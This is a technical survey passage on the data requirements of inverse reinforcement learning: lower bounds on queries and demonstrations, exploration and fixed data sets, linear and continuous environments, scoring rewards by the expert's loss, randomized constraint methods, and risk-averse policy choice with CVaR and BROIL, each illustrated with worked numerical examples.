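With 100 states, 4 actions, both discount factors at 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 324 million queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. An error of ε in Q\* can cause a policy loss of 2ε/(1 − γ′), which is 20ε here, so limiting the policy loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005 and 400 times as many queries, or about 130 billion.

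Metelli and colleagues also assume that every reward that fits the expert in the first environment also fits the expert in the second. When this assumption fails, as in the third-exit example, no number of queries is enough. Their adaptive algorithm, TRAVEL, directs queries to the pairs that matter most for the second environment. On a chain of six states, it reached a near-optimal policy with fewer than half the queries that uniform sampling needed.

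Their guarantee covers two reference rewards fixed in advance, one in the true set and one in the estimated set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a stronger criterion, under which every reward in either set must have a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε in every entry. The largest difference between any reward and its closest counterpart is the Hausdorff distance between the sets.

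Guaranteeing accuracy for every reward at once takes more transitions than guaranteeing it for one. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 next states with equal probability, and the learner has observed 1,000 transitions. If someone assigns each state a value of 1 or −1 before seeing the data, the estimated average value of the next state is typically off by about 0.03. The error rises to about 0.25 if they choose the values after seeing which states' estimated probabilities are too high or too low. A guarantee for every reward must cover this worst case, which multiplies the number of transitions needed by a factor that grows with the number of states.

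### Where the factors in the lower bound come from

In this setting, no algorithm can meet the guarantee in every environment with fewer queries than the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S).

Uniform sampling, which queries every state, action and step equally often, matches this up to logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both the rewards and the dynamics may differ from step to step.

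The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In the simpler one, the expert always takes the same action, which leads to a good or a bad absorbing state with equal probability. One other action reaches the good state slightly more often, and all the rest have equal odds too. Suppose ten steps remain, with a reward of 1 per step in the good state and −1 in the bad one. If the better-odds action reaches the good state with probability 0.505, it yields 0.1 more in expected later rewards. For the expert not to choose it, the expert's action must have an immediate reward at least 0.1 higher. A learner that overlooks the better-odds action will accept rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour.

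Telling a probability of 0.505 from 0.5 takes about 108,000 queries of that action if each kind of mistake may happen 5% of the time. The same difference in probability has a larger effect on value in a longer episode, so the learner has to measure probabilities H times as precisely, which takes H² times as many queries. It has to do this for every state and action, since any of them could be the one whose probability differs, and for every step, which gives the third factor of H. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its observations across steps, and the bound contains H² instead of H³. The factor log(1/δ) accounts for the extra queries needed for greater confidence.

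The S inside the brackets comes from the other hard problem. There, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, and each alternative action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. With 100 next states, more than a million of these patterns differ enough to matter. Fano's inequality shows that the number of queries needed to identify the right pattern is proportional to the number of next states.

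The expression is about 4 × 10⁹ for 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The theorem requires at least 12 steps and a δ of at most 1/32, so the table uses H = 12 and δ = 0.03 to show the effect of the constants.

| | Queries | Time at a million queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound with its constants | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| The expression without constants | 7.2 billion | 2 hours |
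| Enough for uniform sampling, with all constants and logarithms | 620 billion | 7 days |

The two bounds grow at the same rate, but in this example they differ by a factor of about 400,000. The expression is useful for predicting how the amount of data needed changes, for instance that halving ε quadruples it, but not for deciding when to stop collecting data.

### Expert actions are the smaller part

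The learner needs far fewer expert actions than transitions. A strictly optimal expert never takes a suboptimal action, so the learner only needs to know which actions the expert takes, not how often. For a deterministic expert, one observation per state and step is enough, which comes to 1,200 observations in the example with H = 12.

The learner needs more demonstrations when the expert varies between equally good actions. If every action the expert uses in a state has a probability of at least 0.1, formulas in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* put the requirement between about 5,000 and 270,000 expert actions, compared with up to 620 billion transitions. Neither limit on expert actions depends on ε. Once the learner has identified which actions the expert uses, it can refine the feasible set using only the simulator.

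The bounds for softmax centroids do depend on ε, because in that case the expert's action frequencies carry information about the size of the Q-values.

### When a small error in the dynamics has a large effect

The feasible set results apply to rewards that can differ for every state, action and step. The original PolicyWalk gives each state one reward, and the feasible set for such rewards can change abruptly.

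Suppose an optimal expert goes right because "right" leads to the better of two rooms with probability 0.501 and "left" does so with probability 0.5. If rewards depend only on the room, a learner that estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501 has to conclude that the expert prefers the other room. If actions can have their own rewards, the learner can also explain the choice by a tiny bonus for going right, so a reward close to the true one still fits. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even an arbitrarily small estimation error can cause this jump in the inferred reward. Jumps also occur when rewards must stay the same over time, and when the expert's action must win by a fixed margin.

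Komanduru and Honorio avoid such near-ties by assuming that the true problem has a margin. Near-ties affect a softmax sampler with bounded rewards less, because such a small difference in Q\* hardly changes the likelihood, so the posterior stays close to the prior instead of reversing.

### Exploration and fixed data sets

A learner can query any state only in a simulator. A robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and it may almost never reach some states, so no algorithm can guarantee an accurate reward everywhere. The usual remedy is to weight the error at each state by how often a policy visits it, add up the weighted errors, and use the total for the policy that makes it largest. An error of 1 in a state that no policy reaches more than once in 1,000 episodes then adds at most 0.001 to the total.

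Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL for this setting in 2022. It explores by running whole episodes and needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this again gives 4 × 10⁹, but only because H² equals S here. Unlike the previous result, AceIRL's guarantee concerns the value of policies and uses a reference pair of rewards, as Metelli and colleagues did in 2021. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is an easier problem than approximating the whole set, and that the rewards AceIRL recovers need not stay within any fixed limit. The lack of a limit weakens the guarantee, since an error of 0.1 means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

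IRL requires about as many exploration episodes as reward-free exploration, in which an agent gathers enough data to plan later for any reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that the two problems share the same lower bound on the number of episodes, and that this bound is tight for both.

With a fixed data set, the learner can't choose which states and actions to sample, so its accuracy depends heavily on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the states and actions that matter. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) shows that the error depends on a ratio for each state and action: how often the policy of interest visits it, divided by how often it appears in the data. If a policy takes an action in 20% of episodes and the recordings contain it in 0.2%, the ratio is 100, and the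 learner has a hundredth as much data on that action as it would if the policy itself had produced the recordings.

A learner that gathers its own data can mix exploratory policies so that, at each step, the sum of these ratios is at most of order SA for every policy at once. After K episodes, one term of the error is then of order √(H⁴SA/K). Reducing that term to 0.1 in the case with 10 steps takes about 400 million episodes, or 4 billion steps.

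The ratio can be infinite in a fixed data set. Recordings of an expert who always goes right contain no transition for "left". Without separate information about where "left" leads, the learner can't determine which rewards make "right" the better choice, however many recordings it has. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proposed in 2024 to report two sets of rewards in such cases: those that fit under every possible completion of the missing dynamics, and those that fit under at least one. The distance between the two sets shows how much the gaps in the data matter.

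Many users of Bayesian IRL avoid this problem because they have a simulator or a map of the environment, but those who estimate the dynamics from the expert's own recordings still face it.

### Fast rates for maximum-entropy experts

If the learner knows the dynamics, it only needs data on the expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this case for maximum-entropy experts and rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. It analyses an estimator that chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the expert's observed performance and the optimum, counting the entropy bonus.

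The apprentice's accuracy is measured by the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and its own. With d features and n expert trajectories, this divergence is of order d/n if the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct. For large n it averages d/(2n), which does not depend on the length of the episode. With 10 features and 1,000 trajectories, the average is 0.005, and at that divergence the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between the two policies.

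Reducing the error bound tenfold takes ten times as many trajectories, rather than the 100 times required under earlier guarantees, because the new bound shrinks as 1/n in the number of trajectories n instead of 1/√n.

The weights converge at the same rate if their squared error is weighted by how strongly behaviour responds to each combination of features. In the left-or-right example, the standard error of R − L after 100 visits is about 0.23, and its square is 0.051. The sensitivity of behaviour to R − L is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Multiplying the squared standard error by this sensitivity gives 0.01, which is one parameter divided by 100 visits. The theorem gives no bound on the error in the common level of L and R, which does not affect behaviour.

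When the dynamics are deterministic, a lower bound in the same paper matches the rate up to logarithmic factors, so no estimator can do substantially better, even if the learner already knows the weights approximately. When the dynamics are random, chance variation in the observed transitions adds noise to the estimates, so the divergence can be larger than d/n. Maximum likelihood might avoid this extra noise, but its objective can then have several local optima, so the estimate may be hard to compute.

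When the dynamics are deterministic and rewards are linear in the features, the log-likelihood of complete trajectories from a maximum-entropy expert is concave. Under a uniform or Gaussian prior, the posterior then has no separate peaks that a random walk could miss. This is not guaranteed when the dynamics are random.

The fast rate applies only once n exceeds a threshold. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give explicit constants for a similar setting, in which the expert demonstrates in several environments. By their formula, the guarantee begins after about 250 million trajectories for a problem with 10 features, 10 steps, feature vectors of length at most 1, β = 1 and deterministic dynamics. This assumes that each trajectory adds one unit of information about every combination of features.

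That figure comes more from the proof technique than from the problem. The proof approximates the loss with a quadratic, and the threshold ensures that the estimate is close enough to the truth for the approximation to hold. Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter initial phase was enough in their experiments. Past the threshold, the squared error is at most about 40 times the large-sample value, multiplied by a logarithm. If the expert is not quite optimal for the assumed β, an additional error proportional to its suboptimality remains.

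### What the bounds mean for a posterior sampler

These bounds don't cover how many reward functions to sample. They give the amount of data, calculated before any is collected, that is enough even in the worst environment of a class. A posterior describes what the collected data supports, and it can be narrow after far less data than the bounds require.

The transition counts matter only if the sampler uses estimated dynamics. The usual posterior treats the estimate as exact, so it leaves out the estimate's error. Suppose "right" leads to the right-hand state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left-hand one, R − L is 1, and β is 1/9. The learner can infer only the product 0.9 × (R − L) from the expert's choices. After 10,000 visits, the posterior standard deviation of R − L is about 0.025. But if the learner estimated the 0.9 from 20 transitions, the error in that estimate alone causes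 a typical error of 0.075 in the inferred R − L. The posterior is therefore about three times too narrow, and more demonstrations would narrow it further without removing the error.

About 185 transitions would make the two sources of error equal. This is far fewer than billions because only one probability matters here, and its estimate does not have to work for every possible reward. A user who cannot collect more transitions can draw the transition probabilities from a separate posterior and sample rewards under each draw, which widens the result by the right amount.

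### How fast the posterior narrows

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a convergence theorem for KD-BIRL but gives no rate. There appear to be no published finite-sample rates for the reward posterior in IRL.

General statistics gives part of the answer. If the list of candidates is finite and the model of the expert is correct, the odds against a wrong candidate that predicts different behaviour grow exponentially with the number of visits. For example, if the true R − L is 1, each visit to the start state adds an average of 0.083 to the log odds against a candidate with R − L = 2. After 100 visits, the odds against it are typically about 4,000 to 1.

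With a fixed number of continuous rewards, the posterior standard deviation eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of visits, in the directions of reward space that the expert's behaviour reveals. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameters. The theorem requires a correct model of the expert and a prior that does not exclude the true rewards, and it doesn't give a value of m above which the approximation is accurate.

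When the model of the expert is wrong, the posterior still narrows at the same rate, but its width may no longer match the actual error. For instance, a person may make a choice once at the start of a recording and then repeat it ten times out of habit. A softmax likelihood treats these as ten independent choices, so the posterior standard deviation is too small by a factor of about three. The large-sample formula in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the error of the estimate depends on how much whole trajectories vary. A user can check the posterior by refitting the reward to random resamples of whole trajectories and comparing the spread of the estimates with the posterior's width.

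## What can be learned in large and continuous environments

A pole balanced on a cart has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Dividing each into 100 levels gives 100 million states. With two actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the tabular lower bound, ignoring constants, is about 2 × 10²¹ queries, which would take more than 60 million years at a million queries a second. Doubling the number of levels per variable multiplies the number of states by 16 and the number of queries by about 250.

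A learner can avoid this growth only if what it observes in one state tells it something about others. Some researchers assume that the dynamics and rewards are smooth, so that nearby states behave alike, and build both from a short list of basis functions. Others assume a linear Markov decision process, in which

p(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ.

The learner knows the d features φ of each state and action, but not μ or θ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, knowing φ is enough for the amount of data required to depend on d instead of the number of states.

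### Linear structure and the feasible set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even in a linear environment, learning the feasible set in IRL takes at least on the order of S observations of the expert, where S is the number of states.

Their later work gives a short proof that a learner may need to see the expert in every state. Suppose an episode lasts one step, starts in any of S states and offers two actions. A single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action earns a reward of θ in every state and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 fits. A learner that has not seen the expert in every state cannot tell which case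 applies.

The linear assumption restricts the dynamics and the reward, but the expert may still act differently in each state. If the expert's policy is already known, on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states.

The two cases in the proof hardly differ in practice. With a million equally likely starting states and θ = 1, the expert who deviates in one state loses an average of a millionth of a point per episode. The feasible set excludes θ = 1 because of that loss, just as it would if the loss were 1 point.

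The demonstrations also don't need to cover every state if the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy for a linear reward, because the same d weights determine its behaviour in every state. The error of order d/n in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore holds in continuous spaces too.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* goes beyond linear rewards, again for maximum-entropy experts. Its method, GenPQR, removes the ambiguity with a normalisation, for example that some "anchor" action a₀, such as doing nothing, earns zero in every state. In that case the calculation has three steps:

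1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, which gives an estimate of π(a|s).
2. Fit V by regression, using V(s) = −(1/β) log π(a₀|s) + γ · E[V(s′)], where s′ follows from taking a₀.
3. Compute r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)], where s′ now follows from a.

The error bound has separate terms for the classifier and the value estimates, so any classification and regression methods with known accuracy can be used. The result also depends on the normalisation being correct. If doing nothing is rewarding in some states, the method shifts that reward onto other actions.

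### Scoring rewards by the expert's loss

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli chose to keep the optimal expert and change the question. They score any given reward by

score(r) = J\*(r) − J^E(r),

where J\*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy achieves. The score is thus the policy loss of the expert's own policy. A score of 0 means that r is in the feasible set, and a larger score means a worse fit.

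Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. The table gives scores for three of their rewards and two others.

| Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the first three rewards is feasible, but the first two nearly explain the choice and the third does not. The first two have the same score because we can't tell from the choice of the muffin how the expert ranks cake and soup. The last two rows show a weakness of the score. Shrinking a reward shrinks its score, and the zero reward always scores perfectly, so scores are comparable only between rewards of similar scale.

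Noisy experts cause another problem. In the left-or-right example, an expert who goes right 73.1% of the time loses 2.42 under the true reward, where R − L = 1. The same expert loses nothing if L = R, so the score favours L = R over the true reward. For such experts, Lazzati and colleagues measure how far the loss lies outside a range the user specifies in advance. But even if the user knows that the loss is exactly 2.42, a reward with R − L = −0.37 fits as well as the true one, although it ranks the exits in the wrong order. Under the softmax model, better actions are more frequent, so its likelihood easily separates the two rewards.

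### The algorithm and its data requirements

The algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in two phases. In the first, it gathers transitions by reward-free exploration. In the second, it receives a candidate reward r and does the following:

1. Add up r along each demonstration and average the totals, which estimates J^E(r).
2. Plan for r using the exploration data, which estimates J\*(r).
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and accept r if the result is at or below a threshold.

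If each score is accurate to within ε, raising the threshold by ε ensures that the algorithm accepts every reward it should, while lowering it by ε instead ensures that the algorithm accepts no reward it should reject.

For linear environments, the required numbers of demonstrations and exploration episodes are at most of order

H³d log(1/δ)/ε² and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value. For one reward, it requires about H²/ε² · log(1/δ) demonstrations. To cover all linear rewards at once, the proof uses the fact that the estimate of J^E is linear in the weights, so the largest error over a box of weights occurs at a corner. With d weights for each of H steps there are 2^(dH) corners, and the logarithm of that number supplies the extra factor dH. (The printed constants are too small by a factor of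 4, because total rewards between −H and H span a range of 2H.)

With 10 features, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these expressions give about 3 million demonstrations and 1.3 billion episodes. Accepting an error of ε = 1, on totals that range from −10 to 10, reduces them to about 30,000 and 13 million. These numbers are still large, but they are the same whether the environment has a hundred states or a continuous state space.

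Exploration is essential because, as in small environments, recordings of one action do not show where other actions lead. For fixed data sets, Lazzati and colleagues therefore report the best and worst scores that the unseen dynamics allow, but they have an algorithm for this only for tabular environments.

### Testing the draws from a sampler

CATY-IRL evaluates only the rewards it is given, so it avoids the impossible task of listing a feasible set with infinitely many members. It works well with a posterior sampler, which produces a finite list of candidates. Its scores measure the expert's loss under each reward separately, whereas the posterior probabilities only compare rewards with one another. If the expert's loss is large under every sampled reward, the expert may be much noisier than the user believed, or the set of candidates may not contain a good explanation.

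The number of demonstrations needed to score a fixed list of rewards grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, even without linear structure. With 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is on the order of 100,000 for a thousand rewards and 170,000 for a million. This count holds only if the user fixed the list before seeing the demonstrations. Posterior draws depend on the demonstrations, so the user should score the draws on a separate batch of demonstrations or rely on the larger count that covers all rewards.

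Computing each score also requires J\*(r), which means solving a planning problem. ValueWalk largely avoids this step because its samples come with Q-values, although these are approximate in the continuous version.

Scores can also combine evidence from several imperfect experts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask for an upper limit on each expert's loss and keep only the rewards under which every expert stays within its limit. To fix the scale, they require rewards to be at least 0 and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. They prove that a new expert is certain to narrow the set of possible rewards if its limit is below the share of time it spends on previously unseen pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If 400 pairs have been seen and the new expert spends 20% of its time on unseen ones, its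 limit must be below 0.0005 for this guarantee to apply. People can rarely state their own losses that precisely, and a limit set too low can exclude the true reward.

### Basis functions on an interval

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, look for one reward that makes a known policy optimal. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the actions are finite in number, and the learner can sample a next state from anywhere. They write the dynamics of each action as

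P(s′|s) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢ(s′) Zᵢⱼ φⱼ(s),

where the basis functions φᵢ are, for example, sines and cosines, scaled so that the integral of φᵢφⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action, draw n states uniformly and observe one next state from each. Estimate Zᵢⱼ as twice the average of φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s), for the first k basis functions.
2. Use these coefficients to express the advantage of the expert's action over each alternative as a linear function of the reward's coefficients.
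3. Lay a grid over the interval so that no state is further than c from a grid point.
4. By linear programming, find the smallest reward coefficients for which the expert's action wins by at least 1 at every grid point.

Smoothness covers the gaps in the grid. If the advantage changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, it falls by at most cρ between a grid point and any nearby state. As in Komanduru and Honorio's tabular work, the true problem must have a margin Δ by which the expert's action wins everywhere. The algorithm then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if n is of order

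k² log(k/δ) / (Δ − cρ)².

For 10 basis functions, Δ − cρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 53,000 transitions per action. The full formula also contains the constant 512 and the factor 1/(½ − γD)⁴, where D is the largest row sum of the absolute values of Z. With three actions, γ = 0.3 and D = 1, the full formula gives 30 billion transitions per action.

The formula also requires γD to be below ½. If the basis includes a constant function, as the standard sines and cosines do, D is at least 1, because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. The theorem therefore covers only discount factors below 0.5, which give a very short horizon for most tasks. The restriction may come from the proof rather than from the algorithm itself. Dexter and colleagues tested the algorithm with γ = 0.7 and D = 1.45, well outside the theorem's conditions, and its failure rate still fell as n/k² grew, as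 predicted.

The number of basis functions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten functions for each of six variables make a million products, so Z has a trillion entries. If each variable evolves independently of the others, six separate 10 × 10 matrices are enough. The variables must also evolve independently under the expert's policy. A driver who brakes because the car ahead is close does not meet this condition, since the speed then depends on the distance.

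### Infinitely many constraints

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, allow continuous actions as well, and replace the grid with random points. They work with costs, but the idea is the same for rewards. For a reward r and a function u that stands in for the optimal value, define the shortfall of an action as

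g(s, a) = u(s) − γ · E[u(s′)] − r(s, a).

The expert is optimal for a reward r if and only if some u makes g at least 0 everywhere and equal to 0 wherever the expert goes. Both conditions are linear in r and u, so finding a reward is a linear feasibility problem, but it has one constraint for every state-action pair.

Kamoutsi and colleagues write r and u as weighted sums of basis functions to make the number of unknowns finite. They allow g to be as low as −ε anywhere and its discounted total along the expert's path to be as high as ε, then look for the smallest ε. A reward found this way has a score of at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), or 11ε for γ = 0.9. They also require g to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. This excludes constant rewards, which make all actions equally good.

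The number of constraints is still infinite, so the scenario approach draws N of them at random and ignores the rest. It requires a convex problem that has a unique solution whichever constraints are drawn, as *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) sets out.

A problem with one unknown shows why a finite number of constraints can be enough. Suppose the aim is to find the smallest x that is at least as large as every number in an infinite set, and the program uses only N numbers drawn at random from that set. Its answer is the largest number drawn. It violates more than a share v of the constraints only if all N draws missed the top share v of the set, which happens with probability (1 − v)^N. For v = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, 299 draws are enough.

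With n unknowns, at most n of the sampled constraints hold the solution in place, and removing the others would not move it. Pick any n constraints and suppose that the solution they determine violates more than a share v of all constraints. The other N − n draws all happen to agree with it with probability at most (1 − v)^(N−n). Since there are C(N, n) ways to pick n constraints out of N, the probability of a bad solution is at most

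C(N, n) · (1 − v)^(N−n).

Kamoutsi and colleagues used nine basis functions for the cost and three for the value in their experiment. ε is a further unknown, so n = 13. For v = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 10,000 constraints.

This derivation counts overlapping cases more than once. A sharper one replaces the formula with the chance of fewer than n successes in N trials, each with success probability v:

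Σ C(N, i) · vⁱ · (1 − v)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

About 1,940 constraints then suffice. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012) state in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* that bounds of this kind are tight in general. The version of the bound in the IRL paper has one more term in the sum and requires about 2,060 constraints.

### Random constraints compared with random rewards

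These 1,940 draws are state-action pairs, not candidate rewards. The program checks a reward at each pair, and the method returns only one reward.

| What the user collects | What more of it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draws of reward functions | The accuracy with which they describe the posterior | Computing |
| Randomly drawn constraints | The share of states and actions where the returned reward respects the optimality conditions | Computing |
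| Demonstrations | Knowledge of the expert's behaviour | The expert's time |
| Transitions | Knowledge of the dynamics | Access to the environment or a simulator |

In the third-exit example, R could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The scenario approach would return one value, and using two million constraints instead of two thousand would give no more information about the other possible values. A posterior sampler would show the whole range. However, the scenario approach replaces a long random walk with a single linear program, and its user knows in advance how many draws are required. That number does not apply to posterior draws, because its proof relies on a few constraints determining the solution.

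### From rare violations to small ones

Even if a reward violates only 1% of the constraints, those violations could be large, so the percentage alone is not a guarantee about the reward. Large violations are unlikely if g is smooth. When a smooth g falls well below its limit at one point, it is also below the limit throughout a neighbourhood, which the random draws would probably have hit. The user therefore has to set v to the probability of the smallest neighbourhood that matters.

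The neighbourhood's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of variables. If the neighbourhood spans a tenth of each variable's range, its probability is 0.01 with one state variable and one action variable, so 1,940 constraints are enough. With six variables in total, the probability is one in a million, and the number of constraints rises to 19 million. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest drawing more constraints from places the expert visits, but leave the analysis to future work.

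If the learner does not know the dynamics and the expert's policy, it also needs demonstrations and several sampled next states for each constraint. The formula requires about 130 million demonstrations with nine basis functions no larger than 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the smallest weight limit that the theorem allows for two variables.

The experiment needed far less data than the theory requires. It used a one-dimensional control problem in which the expert minimises the cost function x² + a², which keeps the state x and the action a small. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of finding a cost that nearly explains the expert rose with the number of constraints, as the theorem predicts. The test was favourable because x² and a² were both among the basis functions. It also checked only whether the expert was nearly optimal under the learned cost, a condition that many costs other than the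 true one would meet.

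## Choosing a policy from the draws and bounding its loss

A posterior sampler returns hundreds or thousands of candidate rewards, but an apprentice can follow only one policy. The user must choose that policy and then find out how much it might lose if the true reward resembles one of the less favourable draws. Both tasks require computing time but no further demonstrations.

### The best policy on average

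The simplest choice is to average the sampled reward functions and find the optimal policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the lowest expected loss over the posterior.

1. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state is V^π(s) = w(s, π) · r, the weighted sum that PolicyWalk also uses, with weights that depend only on the policy. The posterior average of V^π(s) is therefore w(s, π) · E[r], which is the value of π under the average reward.
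2. The optimal policy for the average reward has the highest value in every state at once. By step 1, it also has the highest posterior average value in every state.
3. The expected loss in a state is E[V\*(s)] − E[V^π(s)]. The first term is the same for every π, so the policy that maximises the second term minimises the loss.

In the left-or-right example, after a single "right", the posterior average of R − L is 0.54, so going right earns more under the average reward. Averaging the losses directly gives 1.55 for "always go right" and 6.45 for "always go left". The difference is 4.9, which equals 9 × 0.54 after rounding, consistent with step 1.

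The theorem as printed is broader than this. Its loss is a p-norm over states, and the same policy is supposed to be best for every p. The argument holds only for p = 1, which adds up the losses of all states. Suppose two rewards, A and B, are equally likely and the environment has two junctions. At the first, going left loses 1 under A and going right loses 3 under B. At the second, going left loses 1 under B and going right loses 1.1 under A. Going left at both has the lowest expected total loss, 1, but one junction always loses 1. Going right at the second junction instead raises the expected total to 1.05 but lowers the expected value of the larger loss from 1 to 0.55. The average reward can therefore give the wrong policy for a user who cares about the worst starting state.

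The theorem also does not cover the loss under the true reward. It is consistent with Choi and Kim's chain, where the policy planned with the posterior mean contradicted the expert, because that policy can still have the lowest loss averaged over all the candidate reward functions.

### What the average hides

Suppose a robot can cross an unfamiliar floor tile or take a detour worth 0. The tile is worth +1 in 90% of the draws and −5 in the other 10%. The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so a robot that plans with the average reward crosses the tile.

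Crossing loses nothing in 90% of the draws and 5 in the other 10%, so its expected loss is 0.5. The detour loses 1 in 90% of the draws, so its expected loss is 0.9. Crossing is the right choice for someone who cares only about the average, but its average reward of +0.4 doesn't show that it can lose 5.

Crossing the tile repeatedly doesn't reduce this risk, because the tile's reward is unknown to the robot but the same on every crossing. A thousand crossings earn a total of either +1,000 or −5,000. If the tile were instead slippery and caused an accident on a random tenth of crossings, a thousand crossings would earn a total close to 400.

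### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the unfavourable draws. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. At the 95% level, both measures are 5 for crossing the tile and 1 for the detour, so a cautious user takes the detour.

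After one "right" in the left-or-right example, "always go right" loses 0, 9 or 18, with probabilities 0.854, 0.120 and 0.026. The value at risk at 95% is 9. The worst 5% of cases include all the losses of 18 and some of the losses of 9, so the CVaR is 13.8.

One weakness of value at risk is that it doesn't reflect how large the losses in the tail are. If the tile were harmful in only 4% of draws, the value at risk at 95% would be 0 whether the harm was 5 or 5,000. The CVaR would be 4 for a harm of 5 and 4,000 for a harm of 5,000.

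Value at risk can also penalise hedging. Suppose one tile causes a loss of 5 in 4% of draws, and a second tile causes the same loss in a different 4%. A robot that always uses the same tile has a value at risk of 0. A robot that picks a tile at random has an expected loss of 2.5 in 8% of draws, so its value at risk is 2.5, although its CVaR is also 2.5, down from 4 for a robot that always uses the same tile. Because mixing two policies can make the value at risk worse than it is for either, finding the policy with the lowest value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. CVaR is convex, so it does not have this problem.

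### Trading the average against the tail

Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik use this property in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a method known as BROIL. It looks for the policy that maximises

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the return).

The CVaR is now the average return over the worst 1 − α fraction of the draws, so higher is better. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, BROIL gives the policy for the average reward, and at λ = 0 it maximizes only the CVaR.

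BROIL solves this as a linear program, with each of N draws counting equally. Its main unknowns are the numbers u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return under draw rᵢ is then rᵢ · u, which is linear in u. The program maximises

λ · (1/N) Σ rᵢ · u + (1 − λ) · [σ − Σ zᵢ / ((1 − α)N)]

subject to three sets of constraints:

- zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every draw, so that zᵢ is the amount by which the return under draw i falls short of σ.
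- Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state, where p₀ is the starting distribution and the last sum covers all s′ and a′. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals.
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The program also optimizes over σ, whose optimal value is the quantile where the tail begins. At that value, the expression in square brackets equals the CVaR. The policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b).

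In the tile example with α = 0.95, a robot that crosses with probability q has an average return of 0.4q and a CVaR of −5q. The objective is q(5.4λ − 5), so the robot crosses only if λ is above 0.926. With the two harmful tiles, the program splits the crossings equally between them for any λ below 1.

The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, one for each draw, and σ. Once the draws were available, a laptop solved it for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on average. The program needs a list of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises the same objective by gradient steps on the policy, which also works with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

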